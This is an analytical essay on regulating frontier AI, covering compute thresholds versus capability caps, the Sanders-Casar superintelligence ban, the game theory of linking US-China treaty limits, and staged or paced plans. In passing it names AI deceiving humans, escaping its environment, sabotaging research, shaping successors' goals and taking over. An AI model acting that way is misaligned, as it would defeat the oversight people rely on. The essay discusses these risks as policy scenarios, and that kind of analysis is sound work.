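In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence in the United States, regardless of the safeguards a company adopts. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

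The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, started with a broader definition. Their one-page summary from earlier in September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A model that writes software, proves theorems and passes professional exams arguably fits that description already. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* instead refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The difference in wording can determine whether the ban covers models already on sale. Even with the narrower wording, a court would have to decide what counts as a domain and which humans to use for comparison.

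The definition based on destroying humanity avoids those questions, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it, and regulators who waited for events to show that it did would find out too late. The bill therefore adds two buffers. The first bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Testers can look for these capacities, but existing models can already deceive people to some degree, so officials would have to decide how much of that ability to allow.

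The second buffer is a compute threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause covering systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 405B crossed in 2024. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, which partly answers Ball's worry that thresholds become outdated. So even legislators who want to ban a capability used a compute threshold for the part of the bill that has to work immediately.

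The bill is far more definite about enforcement than OpenAI's proposals. The department would review advanced models and approve them before release, and individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, and The Standard reports that both chambers referred it to committee.

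OpenAI's ceiling could stop companies before anyone knew what systems above it could do, but each milestone would give companies a chance to declare that they had done enough. The bill's permanent ban avoids that problem because it has no milestones, but its limit may be so high that, once the pause ends, a company with federal approval could come very close to superintelligence without breaking the ban.

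Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect case-by-case regulation of models to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Companies might then continue dangerously with official approval. Westover and Sheffield were writing about Amodei's proposals for legislation, but their criticism also applies to OpenAI's thresholds, which depend on someone judging each model's safeguards, and to the ban, which requires someone to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent.

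Sanders and Casar would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to prevent its development abroad, partly through export controls. The 10²⁵ threshold is part of the domestic pause, and the sponsors do not propose to negotiate it with other countries. The United States would instead negotiate over a capability and use chips as leverage, much as Amodei suggests. Chinese negotiators would have to agree to a definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors revised their own within three weeks.

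## The case for negotiating both in one package

Sanders and Casar would ask China to give up superintelligence while the United States kept its export controls. MIRI's draft treaty would ask American companies to give up most of what they gain from owning more chips. Either government could fairly ask for something in return, and supporters of a package say the other limit would provide it. They also expect a package to discourage cheating, because a government caught breaking the limit that is harder to inspect would lose both agreements.

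### Trading one limit for the other

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett, writing in International Organization (1979), observed that most well-known proposals to link issues looked like attempts by powerful countries to use their bargaining power on one issue to gain concessions on another. They drew a second motive from the economic theory of exchange, which is that governments with different priorities can trade concessions and so complete more deals that benefit both.

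The table below uses invented figures for what each limit is worth to each country, compared with no agreement.

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | −2 | +3 |
| Capability limit | +4 | −1 |
| Both limits | +2 | +2 |

The United States would refuse the compute limit on its own, and China would refuse the capability limit. Both would sign the package.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied how negotiators change the outcome by adding or removing issues and parties. An added issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone. Suppose the United States and China each valued a compute limit at +1 and would sign it. If the United States then insisted on adding a capability limit worth −3 to China, the package would be worth −2 to China,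 which would reject it. Sebenius also warned of transaction costs and unintended complexity.

The argument from trade therefore depends on which country loses from which limit, and by how much.

### What each limit would cost the United States and China

A compute cap would restrict the United States more than China at first, because American companies would have to leave more chips idle. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead, but the research group Epoch AI measures an average gap of about seven months. IFP thinks Chinese labs make up about half of the expected lead through distillation,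 training a model on the outputs of a better one.

Some Americans think the US lead over China could grow. Anthropic has argued that a shortage of compute is what keeps Chinese labs from catching up, and that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. A government that believed this would want large concessions in return for accepting a compute cap.

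Under a limit on training compute, China would at first give up less than the United States, because its developers cannot get enough chips to train at the American scale. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the chips Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president expects slower training and delayed updates, and that Alibaba's chief executive thinks his company's shortage could worsen over the next two years.

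China will probably have less to gain from a compute cap as time passes. According to the same Hindustan Times report, the bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% last year. China could still be short of chips if the total supply is small, but a government that expects to make its own chips has less to gain from a cap that holds back the country with more of them. China therefore has more reason to accept a capability limit in exchange for an American compute limit now than it will in 2028.

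A capability cap would also bind the United States first. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. If negotiators set a cap at 70, American companies would reach it first and then wait while Chinese companies caught up. A package with one compute cap and one capability cap could therefore amount to two American concessions instead of a trade. In that case, the plus sign beside the capability limit in the American column would be wrong.

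The trade is more plausible if the capability limit covers model releases. As Tom's Hardware notes, many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A company can block customers who ask for help with a cyberattack while its model runs only on its own servers, but it loses that control once people have downloaded the model. A rule against releasing models with strong hacking abilities would therefore fall more heavily on Chinese developers.

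Each government also has reason to fear a deal with only one limit. Under a compute cap alone, American companies would lose the use of their extra chips while Chinese companies kept improving their methods and copying American models, so the United States might want a capability limit as insurance. Under a capability cap alone, China would still face export controls, and American companies would have many more chips with which to pull ahead if the cap ever ended, so China might want a compute limit as insurance. This is probably the best version of the argument from trade, because it works even if neither government values a limit for its own sake.

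ChinaTalk gives some reason to doubt that the United States needs much compensation. Each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used, so companies that give up a large share of their compute lose proportionally less ground. Chinese companies would also have fewer new American models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that the United States could perhaps regulate without an agreement with China. If that is right, American negotiators have less reason to hold out for a package.

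### Why a cheat would have more to lose

The second argument for a package is about enforcement. Each government will comply only while it expects cheating to cost more than it gains.

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies a similar problem among companies that compete in several markets and try to keep prices high. A company may have far more to lose from retaliation in one market than it could gain by undercutting its rival there. If the rival threatens to retaliate in every market at once, the threatened loss beyond what is needed to deter undercutting in the first market can also deter it in a second, where collusion would otherwise break down.

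Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, set out the mathematics for two people who repeatedly play two games. In each round of a game, a player gets R if both cooperate, P if both cheat, and T for cheating a partner who cooperates. Players value the next round's payoffs at a fraction δ of this round's, called the discount factor. If they respond to any cheating by never cooperating again, cooperation can last when

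δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose mutual cooperation yields R, mutual cheating yields P, and cheating on a cooperating partner yields T + z in a hard game and T − z in an easy one. With invented payoffs of R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and z = 1, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 in the hard game and 0.33 in the easy game. If the players link the games, so that cheating in either one ends cooperation in both, the two values of z cancel and cooperation in both games needs a discount factor of at least 0.5.

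Linking helps players with a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.6, who could otherwise cooperate only in the easy game. It harms players with a factor between 0.33 and 0.5. They could cooperate in the easy game if they kept it separate, but once they link the games, each does best by cheating in both at once. Montez and colleagues note that a casual reader of the literature may miss this harm. It matters for AI because a government that expects one country to win a decisive lead within a few years may care little about later rounds, and so have a low discount factor.

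### A worked example

This example uses invented figures and adds the difficulty of catching a cheat. Each limit is worth 1 per period to each government. With a discount factor of 0.9, a limit that lasts is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Cheating on either limit brings a one-time gain of 5, but if inspectors catch a government cheating, it loses the full value of the agreement. Inspectors catch 90% of cheating on compute but only 30% of cheating on capabilities.

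If the governments sign two separate agreements, one that cheats on compute can expect to lose 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the gain of 5, so the compute limit holds. A government that cheats on capabilities can expect to lose only 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the capability limit fails.

In a package, a government caught breaking either limit loses both, which are together worth 20. The expected loss from cheating on capabilities rises to 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the capability limit now holds too. Cheating on both limits would gain 10, but the chance of escaping both inspections is only 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%, so the expected loss is 0.93 × 20 = 18.6. Supporters of a package can fairly say that it makes a badly monitored limit enforceable without better monitoring.

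The result changes if inspectors sometimes accuse an honest government, as they might when a capability test gives an ambiguous result. Suppose that they do so in 10% of periods and that any accusation ends the whole package. The package then has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and its value falls from 20 to

2 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5

Cheating also adds less risk than before, because honest governments face accusations too. Cheating raises the chance of an accusation from 10% to 30%, so the extra expected loss is 0.2 × 10.5 ≈ 2.1. This is less than the gain of 5 from cheating, so the capability limit fails again.

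| Arrangement | Expected loss from cheating on compute | Expected loss from cheating on capabilities | Limits worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate agreements | 9 | 3 | Compute |
| Package, no false alarms | 18 | 6 | Both |
| Package, 1% false alarms | 16.3 | 5.3 | Both |
| Package, 10% false alarms | 8.4 | 2.1 | Compute, but not for long |

With these figures, the capability limit fails once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 1.5% per period. At 10%, the compute limit soon fails too. Once both governments expect cheating on capabilities, the capability limit is worth nothing to them, and accusations end the package in at least 30% of periods. The compute limit is then worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 2.7, so a government would gain more by breaking it than by keeping it, even if inspectors were certain to notice. In a separate treaty, the compute limit would have been worth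 10 and would have held.

The parties could reduce this problem by investigating accusations before acting on them. If investigations cut false alarms to 1% without missing more violations, both limits would hold. The Vienna Convention also lets a government respond to a serious breach of a two-party treaty by suspending all or only part of it. But making the response milder or slower also weakens the threat that made the package useful.

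In *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (1998), Thomas, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found a related problem in a model of companies that cannot tell whether poor sales come from weak demand or from a rival's secret price cut. The model begins with two markets that each have a one-in-four chance of a bad signal. If the companies treat the markets separately, collusion breaks down in both with probability 1/16. If one bad signal ends collusion everywhere, that probability rises to 7/16, and collusion can no longer survive in just one market.

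Companies could respond more cleverly by reserving their harshest penalty for when bad signals appear in both markets. Thomas shows why this may fail if one market is easy to observe. In that market, a bad signal appears only when somebody cheats, so a company that cheats only in the other market never triggers the joint penalty. Compute resembles the easily observed market and capabilities resemble the other, so a government that broke only the capability limit would face no added penalty under such a rule.

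### How the two limits relate

The case for a single package also depends on whether either limit would be worth having without the other. In Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linking two separable issues moves unused enforcement power from one to the other, as in the worked example. Linking creates additional enforcement power if the issues are substitutes and reduces it if they are complements.

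Suppose the two limits together are worth 20 to a government. If either would still be worth 16 alone, they are substitutes. Losing one leaves the government only 4 worse off, while losing both leaves it 20 worse off, so the joint penalty of 20 is much larger than two separate penalties, which total 8. If either would be worth only 4 alone, they are complements, and losing one leaves the government 16 worse off. Two separate penalties then total 32, which is more than the joint penalty of 20.

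This weakens a common argument for a package, which is that a compute cap is nearly worthless without a capability limit. If that is true, the two limits are complements, and pooled penalties add least to enforcement. They add most when each limit is a backup in case the other fails.

Montez and colleagues also tested pooled penalties on people in two laboratory experiments. Participants played an easy game and a hard game, either with the same partner in both or with a different partner in each. Those with a single partner often linked the games, and tended to stop cooperating in both after the partner cheated in one. Having the same partner in both games did not raise average cooperation. The published version, *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), calls linkage a double-edged sword because pairs who played both games together cooperated fully more often, but also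 cheated each other in both games more often.

A follow-up experiment, reported in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2025), had worse results. Participants played one game in which they were tempted to cheat and another in which they mainly had to coordinate. Playing both games with the same partner could reduce cooperation and coordination, and it lowered payoffs. Many participants punished cheating only in the game where it happened, which was too mild to prevent it. Occasionally, participants punished it in both games, which disrupted the one that had been going well.

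Governments differ from laboratory participants in many ways, and they could write the joint penalty into a treaty so that nobody had to guess. Their leaders would still have to carry it out. A president might hesitate to give up a working compute limit over a disputed capability test, and a rival who expected that hesitation would treat the two limits as separate regardless of the treaty's terms.

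### Two plans that combine limits

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, proposes a broad package in *A Narrow Path*. The plan's opening phase would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years. It combines limits on what AI systems can do with rules based on compute:

- Nobody may build AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape the environment in which they run. Models must also have bounded and predictable abilities.
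- Developers need licenses for models above certain sizes, which the plan measures largely by training compute. Cloud companies must know who their customers are and be able to shut down a training run.

*A Narrow Path* puts capability caps and compute triggers into one legal framework. Each country would set up a regulator with the power to stop training runs and revoke licenses, and an international treaty would commit governments to the same rules. The framework covers more routes to superintelligence than a compute cap alone would, since a developer who found a very efficient method would still break the rule against AI that improves AI.

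The plan is less convincing as a bargain. The American and Chinese governments would accept the same rules, and ControlAI postpones the problem of a government breaking away to a later phase, after the treaty is in force. It also wants regulators to be independent of political leaders, which is hard to imagine in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party.

A treaty with so many rules also gives governments more occasions to accuse each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rule produced a false alarm in 5% of years and that any alarm ended the treaty. A treaty with one rule would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, while a treaty with four would have less than a 2% chance. A sensible drafter wouldn't let a single alarm end the treaty, but a package as broad as the one in *A Narrow Path* needs a good procedure for disputes much more than a simple compute cap does.

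The AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* this year. According to Semafor, the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on pausing frontier AI research for a couple of years, and its plan includes elaborate measures to stop countries from cheating.

Plan A joins the two limits by stopping the activity that both regulate. A pause in frontier research would hold back both larger training runs and better methods, so governments would not have to trade concessions on a compute limit for concessions on a list of banned capabilities. They would still have to agree on what counts as frontier research, which could revive the same dispute. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group is not against growth, and Semafor's columnist argues that existing models could support years of economic gains as companies build more data centers.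 The columnist also compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed.

### Whether the harder limit would delay the easier one

Critics of a package worry most that the capability limit would delay the compute limit, because nothing would take effect until governments had settled the harder questions about testing. In arms control, linked negotiations have both succeeded and failed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two linked SALT agreements together in 1972, but they left the 1986 Reykjavik summit without a deal because agreement on some issues depended on agreement on another.

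The worked example gives a rough idea of how long to wait for a package. A compute limit that starts today is worth 10. If a package worth 20 is certain to succeed, governments can wait up to six periods for it and still do better than with compute alone. If it has only an even chance of success, they should not wait at all. For AI, the limit also weakens during the wait. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI's drafters assumed, after a two-year delay a 10²⁴ FLOP run could achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

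Linking can also drive away countries that would have signed the easier agreement. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) models countries that first vote on whether to link an environmental agreement to one on shared research. Countries outside an environmental agreement still enjoy cleaner air, so many prefer not to join. Members of a research agreement can keep some of the benefits to themselves, which gives outsiders a reason to sign. Linking the two may bring more countries into the environmental agreement but fewer into the research agreement, and countries that foresee this may vote against linking.

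Some historical evidence supports linkage. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses data on both failed and successful negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Studies of signed treaties alone cannot show whether linkage helped, because they leave out the talks in which negotiators tried it and failed. Poast matched comparable negotiations and found that offers to add trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of an agreement. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

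The linked alliances also seem to have lasted better. In the dissertation, Poast looks at buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought each other and which make risky allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those with other alliances, and their allies broke the terms less often. This fits the idea that a government hesitates to break an agreement when it would lose other benefits too.

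Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found no positive effect of trade offers on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859, so the effect was not universal. Statistical matching also cannot rule out that diplomats offered trade mainly when they already sensed a deal was close.

A larger problem is that trade cooperation was a benefit, whereas a capability limit is a second restriction. Poast's results are therefore more relevant to adding something attractive to a difficult agreement than to joining two difficult ones. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, too, the research agreement attracts countries by giving members something that outsiders lack. The nearest equivalent for AI would be access to chips, which MIRI's draft already reserves for members.

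Access to American chips could be a large inducement for China. IFP estimated that if no chips reached China through exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. But the Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, so it may value American chips less than these figures suggest. An American government would also have to give up its main source of leverage to offer them.

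Negotiators could reduce the harm from waiting by putting a compute limit into force provisionally while they worked on the rest of the package. But the United States would then have made its larger concession first, which would give China less reason to finish the talks on capabilities.

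## The case for agreeing in stages, with one limit triggering the other

The American concession would be much smaller if the first stage were a trigger instead of a cap. A rule that developers must test any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute leaves no chips idle. The United States could accept it without giving up the advantage that China wants to bargain over, so China would still have a reason to keep talking. Supporters of staged agreements would start with rules like this, which cover what the parties can already measure, and leave the harder limits for later. They would write down how the first rules lead to the later limits, so that the two are negotiated separately but still tied in operation.

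Conditional rules can also attract people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. If a restriction starts only when models can do AI research unaided, a government that expects slow progress can sign because it doesn't expect the restriction to apply soon, and one that expects fast progress gets some protection. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, makes a similar point about company safety policies. Much of the debate over AI policy comes down to different hunches about the speed of progress, and a commitment of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that" avoids the need to settle which hunch is right.

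### Compute decides which models to test

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve oversight. But they would not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Crossing the compute threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would inform the choice of safeguards.

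*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds a way to set the capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much additional risk it accepts, such as a given increase in the chance that criminals acquire a biological weapon. It would then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level and use those as the thresholds.

Two laws already follow much of this design.

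| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers covered | All developers of general-purpose models above the line | Mainly those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize risk assessments at release, and report critical incidents |
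| Who can change the line | The European Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European compute threshold but below the Californian one, and DeepSeek-V3 is below both. The European duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the Commission fine developers from August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

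In the EU, crossing the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The developer can try to rebut it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The legal test is therefore about capabilities, and compute is evidence that officials can get early.

Neither law limits what a model may do. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses them. Legislators set a threshold for training compute, which can be counted, and left the harder judgment about capabilities to the companies. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy, and worries that a company could meet such reporting rules without changing much.

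The compute threshold also needs updating over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had an automatic mechanism. It covered models only if the training run used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Because a dollar buys more operations each year, the cost condition would have raised the compute threshold without a new vote. That spares small developers, but anyone worried about algorithmic progress would want the threshold to fall, because better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less compute.

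Governments could use the same design internationally. An essay on international AI projects from Forethought, a research organization, describes a compute threshold so high that only a handful of developers could afford to cross it. Inspectors could then watch each one closely, auditing capabilities at regular intervals during training and perhaps placing supervisors inside the company. The essay argues that companies would rarely risk cheating, because they would face severe penalties and could still profit from models that cannot do AI research. On this view, governments could enforce the rule even if nobody can define the forbidden capabilities precisely.

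Vague definitions cause fewer problems when an overseer can give orders to a company. If the overseer is a joint American and Chinese body, the two governments have to agree that an audit result is bad enough to stop a training run. They could agree now on the compute threshold and the right to audit, but that would only postpone the argument over which results are bad enough.

### A capability finding changes how companies use compute

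The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies exceed this capability threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and toward work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. These incentives would affect how companies use their chips, but the plan wouldn't limit how many they own.

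Fist and colleagues defer even the decision to slow down. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, especially if the government regulates badly. They want preparation now because they think their strategy will be impossible to carry out without it. They favor measures that have few downsides if the risks never appear and don't disadvantage cautious companies or countries. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, add that good preparation might allow AI to advance faster and spread more widely than it does today, since officials who can manage the risks have less reason to impose crude restrictions.

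Two bills introduced in Congress in mid-2026 would supply some of the information. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research, but it would not yet restrict those models.

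This design places no burden on developers until there is evidence of danger, but the evidence may come late. Thresholds on earlier skills could help. A paper in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* proposes that testers look for precursors, the skills a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing, and rank them by how close they are to the unacceptable outcome. For AI research, a hypothetical sequence might be fixing bugs in training code, then designing useful experiments, then planning a whole research program. Reporting could begin when a model can do the first of these, and restrictions when it can do the second.

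If finding a capability triggers restrictions on a developer, the developer has a reason not to find it. Koessler and colleagues raise the same worry about risk thresholds, which can tempt companies to produce low risk estimates. A compute trigger has less of this problem because the developer doesn't get to interpret the result.

The plan's first stage could also antagonize the Chinese government, whose consent the last stage needs. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, both to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations, while preparing for international cooperation. Tighter chip controls would antagonize China if the United States used them to extend its lead.

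### Limiting only the compute that goes into better models

A company can use the same chips to serve customers, study safety or build a more capable model. A rule could restrict only the building of more capable models, so the company would keep earning money from its chips. The AI Futures Project works out such a rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the employees' letter.

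It suggests that each frontier company devote at least 70% of its compute to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities work, which includes training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The group assumes that safety research would also advance capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities work.

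The percentages are easy to write down, but auditors would have to decide what counts toward each. The AI Futures Project identifies several hard cases:

- *Work for customers that comes back as training material.* A developer could sell computing time to another company, which would use a model to produce training data or practice attempts at tasks and sell the results back. The proposed rule would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data.
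- *Safety research that improves models.* Most research is probably a mixture, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. The group would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from this compute. A company that used it for capabilities research would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit.
- *Cheaper operation.* Employees could still find ways to run existing models with less computation, even if no compute were left for training.
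- *Work done early.* Companies could generate large amounts of data before the rule took effect and use it once the restriction ended.

Publication could also make safety work less useful, because researchers might avoid experiments on a company's real production code for fear of revealing it. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, begin with a safety minimum of perhaps 5%, and raise it only once the rule was producing safety research without too much progress on capabilities.

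Such a rule avoids both a ceiling on the size of a training run and a list of forbidden abilities. If American labs have 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, 5% of the American total is also 16 times 5% of the Chinese total. A common percentage therefore preserves the American advantage, while a common FLOP cap on each run would remove part of it. So the United States would find the percentage easier to accept, and China might want something in return.

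### A ladder that starts with the crudest measure

The compute shares are only one step in the AI Futures Project's plan. It proposes that the US government work through a series of measures, beginning with the easiest to impose and moving to ones that work better but are harder to run:

1. *A temporary pause.* Companies stop improving their most advanced models. One way to enforce this is to require them to spend all their compute on outside customers.
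2. *A lasting restriction on research.* The government either sets minimum shares of compute, as above, or limits the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. It could do the latter by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
3. *A limit on risk.* Independent assessors with the access of an employee estimate the danger from each company's continued operation, and the company must stay below a set level.

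The government could test internal models, combine the results in something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tighten the compute shares if capabilities rose too quickly. The parties can put this compute rule in force before they agree on a permitted score, because they would at first use the score only to guide adjustments to the shares.

Unlike most staged plans, the ladder starts with its strictest measure, a full pause. Companies could resume training only once the government had a later measure ready, so they would want the government to finish preparing it. Under a mild compute trigger, they may be content if the next stage never comes. But a full pause is much harder to get through Congress than a duty to test, and the AI Futures Project would skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

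The last measure shows how much the plan leaves open. As an illustration, the group supposes that an unrestrained transition from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. It imagines assessors judging that regulation could reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it translates this into a limit of roughly 1% risk per company per month. If the risks were independent and each company ran at that limit for 17 months, the total would be

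1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. It also admits that risk assessments depend on judgment, so companies would try to influence them and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is a cruder limit but harder to abuse in these ways.

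The group would begin with American law and move to an international agreement as early as possible. The US government could impose its own rules without foreign approval of the auditors. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so acting alone could gain about that much time, while an agreement could gain years or even decades.

Some steps would also have to change in an international version. The US government could check a pause by sending auditors into a few companies, but two rival governments that hadn't prepared might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. During a long agreement, the stock of chips would grow, and developers could use them for training if the agreement collapsed. For this reason, the group's *Plan A* includes an arrangement for the parties to destroy each other's compute, which the domestic plan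 doesn't need.

### A waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule that doesn't require a capability score. The rule is a waiting period during which a company may not use its newest model to improve the next one. This speed limit on AI that improves itself is one of five elements in the federal law the essay outlines, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

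Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of his essay, a qualified agency could extend that. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

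The effect of the wait depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. The table uses invented intervals and assumes that companies can do no work on the next model without using the new one. In practice they could keep using older models, so these figures are upper bounds.

| Interval without the rule | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% longer | 50% longer |
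| 60 days | 23% longer | 150% longer |
| 20 days | 70% longer | 450% longer |

A fixed wait therefore holds back little progress while AI is advancing slowly, but a great deal if AI begins to build its successors quickly. The AI Futures Project likes its own nine-month version for this reason, and notes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. Fixed compute shares, by contrast, gain most of their time at lower capability levels, where the group thinks extra time is less valuable. A nine-month wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

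The rule needs no score, but someone must decide which models "advance the frontier". A company could release many small improvements and argue that none of them advances it. Negotiators could avoid that dispute by applying the wait to every model trained above a stated amount of compute, which would make the rule another compute trigger. They would still have to separate research on capabilities from research on safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a critic's blog, objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that outsiders cannot see whether it keeps to the 14 days.

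If a company may sell a new model during the waiting period, a competitor abroad could use it for AI research at once, or train on its outputs, while the developer still has to wait. The developer could also delay the release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reasons that if learning from American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese labs, and American companies held their models back for six extra months, the Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models in each country might then change little. For the United States, a waiting period that also kept models from the public would be a safer first stage than one that restricted only companies' internal use.

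### Whether the later stages would ever come

Critics of staging can point to Anthropic's record. In 2023 the company published a policy with numbered levels that matched stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and it promised to define the fourth level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detail it had promised on the fourth. The policy then in force gave broad capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the tests for early warning signs that Anthropic had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised its system of levels in October 2024.

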